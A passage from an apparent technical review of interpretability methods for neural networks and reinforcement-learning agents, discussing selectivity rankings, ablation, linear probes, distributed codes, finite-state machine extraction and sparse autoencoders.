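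In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so selective units tended to matter less than others. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. Selective units were also no more important than others in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

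Their formula can't be applied directly to recurrent units because it assumes that activations are never negative. A unit that averaged 0.5 in one condition and −0.4 in the other would score 9, when the maximum is supposed to be 1. The warning is still relevant because many of the studies of agents also looked for units that respond differently when a particular condition holds.

Amjad and colleagues argue that ranking all layers together can hide a positive relation between selectivity and importance. They trained dozens of networks for each setting and scored every unit by how informative it was about the image's class. When they ranked the units of all layers together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing units at random. When they ranked each layer separately, the result mostly reversed, and removing the most informative units did the most damage. Units in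 deeper layers were more informative but also more redundant, so the top of the combined ranking included units whose removal did little damage. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

The paradox probably doesn't explain all of the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues found no positive relation even within the later layers. They removed units one at a time, which makes redundant units look unimportant, and their larger networks used batch normalisation, a way of rescaling activations during training. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relation in networks with batch normalisation and in networks whose units squash their output into a fixed range, as recurrent units do. Their advice to rank each layer separately seems sensible for agents with several recurrent layers. The search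 for collision units in the blind navigation agent, for example, ranked numbers from three layers together.

The importance of selective units can also change during training. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network as it learned to classify ImageNet. In the network's early and intermediate layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training images and then fell. Removing the most selective units from these layers did more harm during that early period than later, but removing random units did even more harm at every stage. In the last layers, removing selective units always did more harm than removing random ones. The researchers describe the selective units that remain in the early and intermediate layers as vestiges of early training.

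### Training a network to do without selective units

Ablation can't show whether a network needs selective units to learn a task, because the rest of the network learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead. They added the term −α · (average selectivity) to the training loss, so a positive α encourages selectivity and a negative α discourages it.

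For an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the results were as follows:

| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from α = 0 |

A moderate reduction in selectivity improved the network, and reducing it to a third did no harm. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. In another network, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by only 2%.

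Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the selectivity had just moved from single units into combinations of units, which the penalty didn't apply to. They searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity hadn't simply moved.

This is good evidence that image classifiers can do without selective units, but a normally trained network may still use the ones it has. *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a similar case in agents that judge which way a noisy cloud of dots is moving. When the researchers trained new agents with a memoryless layer in place of the LSTM, these agents learned faster and responded similarly to task difficulty. But the activity of their units suggested that they reached a decision in a single step instead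 of gradually accumulating evidence. The new agents had found a different solution, so their success doesn't show that the original agents made no use of their memory.

### Units that matter only in rare situations

A unit may also be essential in a few situations that hardly affect the average. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, made this point in reply to Morcos and colleagues. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

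For more than half the units in the layer with these units, removing just that one unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. The worst of 365 results will always look somewhat bad, and with 200 test images per class, a loss of a few points could be chance. Losses of 23 or 50 points are too large to be chance, and they occurred in classes that match what the units respond to. Removing a more selective unit also tended to cause a larger loss on the worst-affected class, but a smaller loss overall.

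Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. Because the units were chosen for their effect on accuracy, removing them was bound to lower it more than removing random ones, but the gap is large.

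An agent's average reward can hide the same kind of specialisation. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of episodes and needs one unit only when it starts in a dead end, which happens 2% of the time. If removing the unit makes the agent fail all of these episodes, its overall success rate falls from 90% to 88.2%. Detecting this difference reliably would take more than 2,000 episodes with the unit and as many without it, but the loss would be obvious in fifty episodes that all start in a dead end.

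To set up such a test, the researcher has to suspect the right situation, and a readable unit can suggest one. If a unit seems to track whether an opponent has the flag, the researcher can compare performance with and without the unit while an opponent has it. The researcher can also feed the recorded observations to both versions of the network and find the steps where their action probabilities differ most, which can reveal a situation nobody thought to test.

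### Encoding a feature and using it

A high-ranking unit may encode a feature that the network never reads from it. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) studied this problem in a multilingual language model that represents each word by the values of 768 units per layer. They used three methods to rank the units by how well they encoded grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. The linear method ranks units by the size of their weights in a linear probe. The Gaussian method uses a probe that assumes the values have bell-shaped distributions, and repeatedly adds the unit that most improves the probe's predictions. The third method ranks units without a probe, by how much their average value differs between, say, past and present tense.

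Researchers often judge such a ranking by how accurately a probe predicts the attribute from only the top units. Antverg and Belinkov tried each ranking with two probes, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. With both probes, every ranking beat a random order and every reversed ranking did worse than random in only about half of the combinations. In the rest, one probe could do better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its best ranking. Accuracy thus depended on the probe as well as the ranking.

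The same question applies to the probe that predicted the blind navigation agent's collisions with 96% accuracy from ten selected numbers in the agent's memory. To judge the selection, one would fit the same kind of probe to ten random numbers from that memory and see how much less accurate it is.

To find out which units the language model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed them and observed the words it predicted. Setting units to zero told them little. They could remove 200 to 400 of the 768 values, depending on the layer, without affecting the output, and the rankings hardly differed. They then tried shifting the top units from their average for one attribute value towards their average for another:

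new value = old value + α · (average for past tense − average for present tense)

with a larger α for higher-ranked units. They counted a success only if the model kept the same basic word and changed the attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish gender in one layer, shifting 50 units succeeded in 37% of cases. Setting the same 50 to zero never did.

The method that needs no probe usually did best on this test, although it had generally done worse than the others when judged by probes. For Spanish number in the last layer, it succeeded in 40% of cases with 80 units, compared with 23% for the linear method with 150 units and 16% for the Gaussian method with 140. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the units encoding an attribute overlap with those the model uses but aren't identical to them.

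Part of this method's advantage comes from the test itself. The shift moves each unit in proportion to the difference between its averages. The method ranks units by the size of that same difference, so its top units move further than those of any other ranking. It is clearer that zeroing units can miss an influence that a well-chosen change reveals. The Sokoban researchers used this when they rewrote planned moves as well as erasing them.

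In recurrent networks too, information that one can read out may not be necessary. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tested a network that has to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on the context. The researchers used linear regression to find the direction in the hidden state that best predicted each variable, such as the strength of the motion or the final choice. They then removed that direction at every time step:

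h_t → h_t − (h_t · v) v

where v is a vector of length 1 along the direction. Removing any one of these directions changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The network may have ignored the information there, or it may have had the same information in other directions, as with the two key units. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

A score based on known brain cells doesn't settle whether a unit matters either. Grid cells in mammals fire at regularly spaced locations, and a grid score measures how closely a unit's activity follows such a pattern. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) found high grid scores in about a quarter of the 512 units of one layer. This layer was not recurrent but a linear layer that received the LSTM's output, trained by supervised learning to predict simulated brain signals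 for place and head direction. When they silenced the grid-like units in an agent that used this layer, it navigated less well. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) objected in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that most networks trained to track their position do so without grid-like units, which appear only when researchers choose particular training signals. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that existing theory predicts which signals produce grid-like units. Both claims can be true, and the silencing result can still hold for the agent that has such units.

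### Removing parts of a control agent

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) removed units from an agent trained on three control tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart, swinging up a pendulum fixed in place, and balancing a pole that started upright on a cart. The network that chose the actions had two hidden layers, with 400 and 300 units, and no recurrent memory. Errors therefore could not build up in a hidden state, but the results may not apply to agents with memory.

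The researchers set blocks of neighbouring units to zero, covering between 5% and 90% of one layer. The blocks were arbitrary, so the study resembles the random part of the three-way test. The researchers did not remove units from the top or bottom of a ranking.

The damage depended on the task and the layer. When the agent only had to balance the pole, it could generally lose up to half of the first layer without effect, but small losses from the second layer were very harmful. For the pendulum, losing up to a third of the second layer made little difference. Some removals increased the reward. Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing something up and the second how to control the cart. This fits the pattern, but the evidence comes from a single agent design and three tasks.

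Units within a layer also differed in importance. In the cart swing-up task, removing units 100 to 119 or 270 to 289 of the first layer made the agent fail, but removing almost any other block of the same size had little effect. A successful ranking would have placed at least some units from these two blocks near the top.

Meyes and colleagues also correlated each unit's activation with the agent's action. In the cart swing-up task, these correlations were mostly weak in the intact agent. After several of the removals that made the agent fail, the remaining units correlated more strongly with the action. They take this as a sign that success depends on units working together. But an agent that has dropped the pole moves differently and receives different observations, so the stronger correlations may result from the failure. In the pendulum task, stronger correlations instead accompanied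 higher rewards.

Of the recurrent agents in the earlier sections, the Sokoban agent has come closest to a full test, because erasing channels that held the plan did much more damage than erasing the same number of other channels. However, that experiment compared groups of channels that people had labelled by hand, rather than the top and bottom of a ranking.

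## What unit rankings miss when information is spread over many units

A ranking that scores units one at a time can completely miss a variable spread over many units, even when the memory as a whole encodes it almost perfectly.

### One variable across 128 units

Suppose a variable y has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and adds the same amount, y/√n, to each of n units. Dividing by √n keeps y's total contribution to the memory's variance at 1, however many units share it. Each unit also contains independent noise ε_i with standard deviation σ:

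h_i = y/√n + ε_i

A trained network usually computes its memory without any randomness, so the noise stands for whatever else each unit responds to. The covariance of a unit with y is 1/√n and the unit's variance is 1/n + σ², which gives a correlation of

r_unit = (1/√n) / √(1/n + σ²) = 1/√(1 + nσ²)

With 128 units and a standard deviation of 0.3, nσ² is 11.52 and the correlation is 1/√12.52, or about 0.28. A single unit therefore explains only 8% of the variance in y.

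Now multiply every unit by 1/√n and add up the results:

s = Σ h_i/√n = y + Σ ε_i/√n

The n small contributions of y add up to the whole of y. The noise terms partly cancel, and their sum has a variance of only σ². The correlation of the weighted sum with y is

r_sum = 1/√(1 + σ²) = 1/√1.09

or about 0.96, so the sum explains 92% of the variance. The number of units has dropped out of the formula, but it has a large effect on what a ranking shows:

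| Units sharing the variable | Correlation of one unit | Correlation of the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| 128 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 512 | 0.15 | 0.96 |

All 128 units have the same true correlation, so sorting them by measured correlation would put them in an order determined by chance. In 1,000 independent frames, the measured correlations would vary around 0.28 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The highest would be about 0.36, and a new recording would probably put a different unit first. If slow changes reduced the effective sample to 51 frames, as in the Atari example, nearly half the units would fall below the 5% significance threshold of 0.27.

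Ablating one unit wouldn't reveal the variable either. Without it, the correlation of the weighted sum falls by about 0.0003. If a probe may use only k of the units, the best correlation it can reach is

r_k = 1/√(1 + nσ²/k)

This is 0.68 for ten units and 0.92 for 64. A researcher can tell whether a code is concentrated or spread out by fitting sparse probes of increasing size and plotting their accuracy. Accuracy levels off after a few units if the code is concentrated and keeps rising if it is spread out.

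The gain from summing units depends on their noise being independent. If every unit contained the same interfering signal, that signal would add up along with y, and the sum would correlate with y at 0.28, no better than a single unit. But if y raised half the units and lowered the other half, a probe would give the two halves weights of opposite sign, which would cancel the shared signal and recover y exactly.

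### Combined, mixed and moving codes

A ranking can also fail when very few units are involved. Suppose a unit in a capture-the-flag agent is on when exactly one of the two flags is away from its base. Each flag is away half the time, independently of the other:

| Own flag | Opponents' flag | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| At base | At base | 0 |
| Away | At base | 1 |
| At base | Away | 1 |
| Away | Away | 0 |

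The unit is on half the time whether the agent's own flag is away or at its base, so its correlation with that flag's status is zero and its AUC is 0.5. The same holds for the opponents' flag. A ranking for either flag would put this unit last, even though the unit depends only on the two flags.

The failure is complete only in this balanced case. If the opponents' flag is away for a fraction q of the time, the unit's average changes by 1 − 2q when the agent's own flag leaves its base. For q = 0.2 the change is 0.6, which would be easy to detect in a ranking. One remedy is to add "exactly one flag is away" to the list of game variables. But 40 yes-or-no questions form 780 pairs, and adding a variable like this for each pair makes chance matches much more common.

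Mixed codes are units that carry several variables at once. Let x and v be independent variables with a variance of 1, such as a ball's position and velocity, and suppose that

h₁ = (x + v)/√2,  h₂ = (x − v)/√2

Suppose one unit encodes x + v and another encodes x − v, where x and v are independent and have equal variance. Each unit has a correlation of 0.71 with x and of 0.71 or −0.71 with v. Their sum recovers x exactly, and their difference recovers v. Yet a third unit that is only a noisy copy of x, with a correlation of 0.8, would rank above both. If a unit carries m independent variables in equal parts, its correlation with each is 1/√m, or 0.33 for nine variables.

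A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units, along directions that overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which does limited harm if few features are active at a time. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot control models, gives both effects as the reason for not interpreting single dimensions directly.

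In a moving code, different units hold a variable at different times. Suppose y is 1 if the goal is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and an episode lasts 30 steps. Unit 1 equals y at step 1 and is zero otherwise, unit 2 does the same at step 2, and so on up to unit 30. Each unit's correlation with y over the whole episode is only 1/√30, or 0.18, but the sum of the 30 units equals y at every step.

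A unit can also encode a variable with a sign that changes over time. If the unit repeatedly cycles through the values y, 0, −y, 0, its correlation with y is zero. If every unit that carries y does this, each with its own timing, a single linear probe fitted to the whole record also fails to recover y. A separate probe for each phase of the cycle would succeed, but each would have only a fraction of the data.

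Fast cycles do occur in trained agents. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes an agent whose hidden state settles into a cycle of about four steps, in episodes of about 500 steps. The researchers conclude that the agent's memory encodes little meaningful information about the task. Ranking by variance or by CHANGE, one of the Doom criteria, would put the units with the largest swings at the top.

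### Whether single units are arbitrary axes

These examples treat a unit as just one direction in the memory among many. There is a good argument that it is more than that, and the easiest way to see it is to start with a network for which the argument fails. Suppose the network has no gates and does no squashing:

h_t = W h_{t−1} + U x_t,  scores = R h_t

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing the memory h with Qh leaves the action scores unchanged if W is also replaced with QWQ⁻¹, U with QU and R with RQ⁻¹. When Q is a rotation, this can spread a variable that one unit held alone over all of them, without affecting behaviour. A ranking of this network's units would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

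Tanh removes most of this freedom because it acts on each unit separately. For two units with summed inputs of 2 and 0, tanh gives 0.96 and 0. If the inputs are first rotated by 45°, both become 1.41 and tanh gives 0.89 for each. Rotating back then gives 1.26 and 0, not the original 0.96 and 0, so the network can't rotate its memory without changing what it computes. It can still reorder its units or flip their signs, so a unit's sign has no meaning by itself.

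Gates provide a more practical reason to keep variables in separate units. Suppose the network has to hold a = 0.5 while b changes from 0.2 to −0.2. If each variable has its own GRU unit, the network closes the update gate for a's unit and opens the one for b's unit. If the units instead hold a + b and a − b, their values must change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7. Both gates must open, and the network must recompute a from the old memory even though a hasn't changed. Small errors in that calculation can build up over hundreds of steps.

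One can therefore expect readable units for yes-or-no facts that a network has to set, hold and erase at different times. The capture-the-flag neurons that track flag possession fit this description.

The argument is weaker when activations stay small. Squashing then barely changes them (tanh(0.1) is 0.0997), so the network behaves almost like the linear one. The argument also doesn't apply to variables that the network always updates together, because no gate has to separate them. If a network has more variables than units, some units must carry more than one.

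The usual penalty on squared weights even encourages spreading, since it is lowest when identical copies share the weight evenly.

### Evidence from trained networks

In the review-reading networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues, a variable runs along a line through the whole hidden state. To find where the memory comes to rest, they searched for fixed points, hidden states that the update leaves almost unchanged when there is no input. Starting from many states that the network visits in normal use, they minimised

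q = (1/n) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where F is the network's update rule. In the network trained on Yelp reviews, the resulting 500 or so points lay along a curve, and its main direction lined up with the readout weights. Such an arrangement is called a line attractor. The memory quickly settles onto the line from nearby and then stays roughly where it is until an informative word arrives. Words like "amazing" move it towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words have little effect. The position on the line is in effect a running count of positive and negative words.

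The traces of single units in the Yelp network looked inscrutable, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues judged this by eye and didn't rank the units by their correlation with sentiment. Two or three principal components held most of the variance in this network's memory, so most units with much activity must be mixtures of the same few signals. Many of them may follow sentiment fairly well, and a ranking might return a long list of units that track sentiment well, with no clear gap between the top ones and the rest. The 128-unit example is different because the direction of y holds only 9% of the total variance.

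Nearly the same mechanism appeared in LSTMs, GRUs, another gated design and simple recurrent networks, so gates alone don't force a network to use separate units. But the task hardly requires separate units, since a model that ignores word order reached 93.4% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 95.1% for the LSTM. The finding may therefore not apply to an agent that has to keep a dozen facts apart.

In *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k*, Stepanik (2023) studied a network that had to infer an opponent's strategy. The data came from 100 people playing a version of rock-paper-scissors against a program. At level 0, the program chose its moves with fixed probabilities. At level 1, it played the best reply to a level-0 player, and at level 2, the best reply to a level-1 player. An LSTM with 50 units learned to predict the program's next move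 with 92% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, excluding rounds when the program moved at random.

The LSTM was not given the program's level. For each of 36 time steps, Stepanik trained a separate small classifier to predict the level from all 50 hidden-state values. After the first few steps, the predictions were correct in over 99% of test cases. When he joined two games in which the program played at different levels, the classifiers predicted the new level correctly after a short period of uncertainty.

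Stepanik saw no obvious relation between individual units and the level, and he infers that the network encodes the level in a combination of units. This is plausible but untested, because he did not score the units individually. The classifiers also had a hidden layer, so they could have worked out the level from a memory that only recorded recent moves. An untrained LSTM would have been a useful control. Each time step had its own classifier, so the result is compatible with both a fixed code and one that changes over time.

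*Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) compared whole hidden states instead of units. One of its tasks, Ring World, has ten positions in a circle, and only one looks different from the rest. The agent moves randomly in either direction and learns to predict when it will see that position again, so it has to keep track of how far it has moved. One kind of network took the previous action as an extra input, and the other used a different set of weights for each action. The first had 15 units and the second had 12, which gave them about the same number of weights. The second kind predicted better.

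To find out why, Schlegel and colleagues recorded 1,000 hidden states from each network and arranged them with t-SNE. A memory that tracks position should form ten clusters. In the networks with separate weights for each action, the states grouped mainly by position. In the best run of the networks without separate weights, the states also separated by position but split strongly by the previous action. In a typical run of those networks, the states didn't separate by position at all.

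The comparison gives a reason for the difference in performance, which no unit-by-unit list would have done. However, it relies on t-SNE plots of a few runs, and t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters. It also doesn't show whether any single unit tracks position.

Networks trained on other tasks develop different patterns of activity. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025), networks that reproduce reaching movements develop rotations of the whole state, and networks that continue a beat develop low-dimensional oscillations. Researchers often study such networks by finding fixed points and approximating the update around them. This is harder for an agent, because it may never encounter the "no input" condition and its actions change its next input. Errors in the approximation can also build up. In the Yelp network, a linear version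 was off by about 10% after one step, and the accumulated errors made it classify whole reviews much worse than the original.

### Probe directions and principal components

A linear probe is the most direct way to recover information spread over many units, but it needs labels. In the 128-unit example, it would give every unit about the same weight and recover y with a correlation of 0.96. Canonical correlation analysis similarly found the ball's velocity in combinations of Breakout units.

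The probe's weights also rank the units poorly. In the invented Breakout example, unit 1 held the velocity plus an unrelated signal, and unit 2 held only that signal. The probe gives them weights of 1 and −1, which are equal in magnitude even though unit 2 contains nothing about the velocity.

A linear probe can't undo every kind of mixing. If the only relevant unit is on only when exactly one of the two flags is away, no weighted sum reveals whether the agent's own flag is away. Adding a second input that shows whether the opponents' flag is away wouldn't help a linear probe, but a nonlinear decoder could combine the two inputs to find the answer. With more powerful decoders, though, some of the knowledge may come from the decoder rather than the agent, as with the floor plans drawn from the blind agent's memory.

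Principal component analysis doesn't need labels. In the 128-unit example, the variance is 1.09 along the direction of y and 0.09 in every direction perpendicular to it, so y would be easy to recover from the first component. But a tool that kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance, as the maze robot's tool did, would keep about 115 of the 128.

Sorting by variance can rank an important component low, as with the maze robot. In the oscillating agent of *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, the leading components would mostly describe the four-step cycle. When the researchers divided the agent's activity into a few discrete states, the states also followed the oscillation rather than the phases of the task.

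Components can also remain mixed. If x and v have the same variance and occupy perpendicular directions, every pair of perpendicular directions in their plane explains the variance equally well. The analysis could return either x and v or x + v and x − v, and the result would not show which pair it had found.

### Turning the memory into a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine replaces the whole hidden state with one label from a limited list. Each label has an action, and a table gives the next label for every combination of current label and observation. There is then no need to work out what each unit holds. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted such machines from trained agents.

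Koul and colleagues first recorded an agent's hidden states and the features it extracted from the screen. They then trained two autoencoders, networks that encode their input and reconstruct it from the code, one for the hidden states and one for the screen features. Every entry of the codes had to be −1, 0 or 1. They inserted both autoencoders into the agent, so that its memory and its view of the screen passed through these codes at every step. When the agent then played worse, they trained it further to match its original action probabilities. Each distinct memory code that appeared during play became a state of the machine.

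In the last stage, a standard algorithm merges interchangeable states, meaning those that have the same action and lead to interchangeable states whatever the agent observes next. On three artificial tasks where the smallest machine was known, this procedure found it in 11 of 12 runs.

Koul and colleagues also applied it to Atari agents with a 32-unit GRU. The ranges cover four sizes of code:

| Game | Agent's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
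|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The losses in the last two games came from rare moments that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player must press a button to continue after clearing the first wall, but the machine waited until time ran out. The method can therefore drop a state that is very important but rarely appears in the record.

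In Pong, each observation led to the same next state regardless of the current state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the agent didn't use its memory. In Bowling and Freeway there was only one kind of observation, so the agents ignored the screen. A ranking of the 32 units couldn't have produced these clear statements about how the agents work. Koul and colleagues didn't try to work out what the individual states meant.

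Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the merged machines hard to interpret because one state could cover screens with nothing recognisable in common. They instead analysed the unmerged machines, which had between 383 and 2,479 states for seven Atari games. They simplified these by collapsing every stretch in which the next state was always the same. This left the decision points, where the next state depended on what the agent saw.

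In one Pong agent, a single decision point at the start of each round led to three different loops of actions. The screens that led into different loops were almost identical, and the agent was responding to a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues then removed branches one at a time and kept each removal if performance held up. Pong needed only one loop. In all seven games, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, so a fixed sequence of actions played as well as the agent.

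This is compatible with the earlier conclusion that the Pong agent reacts to the screen and doesn't need memory, because these versions of the games have no randomness. Each frame of the agent's usual play occurs at a particular moment, so a rule that maps frames to actions can produce the same game as a fixed list of actions.

The same fact makes correlation rankings unreliable on such games. If every episode runs the same way, a unit that only tracks how far the episode has progressed will match the ball's position equally well in all of them. Adding more episodes won't expose the error, but the swapped-episode comparison described for Breakout would.

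The method works less well when the environment is unpredictable. For an agent that lands a spacecraft from varying starting conditions, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points from one machine and 19 of 249 from another. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through mostly different states, so the machines grew large but no easier to understand. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either the method is inadequate or such agents store many separate routines.

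### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which the Sokoban researchers compared with single channels, need no labels. As *Position* (2025) explains, their internal code may be longer than the input, but only a few of its entries can be non-zero at once. A common version computes

z = max(0, W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ z_j. Each feature z_j adds its own column of W_dec to the reconstruction, so a single feature can stand for a pattern over all 128 units. The penalty suits features that are usually off, such as "the agent has just been tagged". It suits a variable like y less well, because y is nearly always non-zero and needs one feature for positive values and another for negative ones, as with solved and unsolved targets in Sokoban.

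Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to an agent that must discover a hidden rule, one of two, for sorting shapes into four buckets. The agent is told only whether each move is accepted. It is a transformer that receives its recent history as input, so it has no recurrent memory, but the same steps would apply to a hidden state.

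One feature was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle into bucket 1. This move is correct under only one of the two rules, and it succeeded about half the time, so the feature seems to mark the agent trying out a rule.

The overall scores need careful interpretation. For each bucket, Tan and colleagues selected the features that, when active, correctly indicated the agent's choice of that bucket at least 80% of the time. Together these features covered every decision that used the bucket, but when at least one was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time, because each feature added its own false alarms. The training loss also rewarded features for predicting the agent's action scores, so features for the chosen bucket were to be expected.

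In some newer recurrent networks, single memory entries are especially unsuitable for ranking. In Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer used in language models, each new piece of text writes to a matrix by adding a product of two vectors, k vᵀ. With 128 entries in each vector, one write can change all 16,384 numbers in the matrix. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, therefore trained sparse autoencoders whose features have the same product form as a write. In 92.4% of 4,851 test cases, replacing a write with the most active feature kept the model's predictions closer to the original than deleting the write did.

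In one part of the model, 316 of the autoencoder's 2,048 features were ever active on the test data, and fewer than 1% of specific features reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. Two researchers who each trained an autoencoder on the same network and ranked its features might therefore have no features in common in their top tens. Ranking the network's own units avoids this problem because they are the same for everyone who studies it.

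According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), autoencoder features haven't consistently beaten simple linear methods on probing tasks in recent evaluations. When the game variable has a label, starting with a linear probe therefore takes less work.
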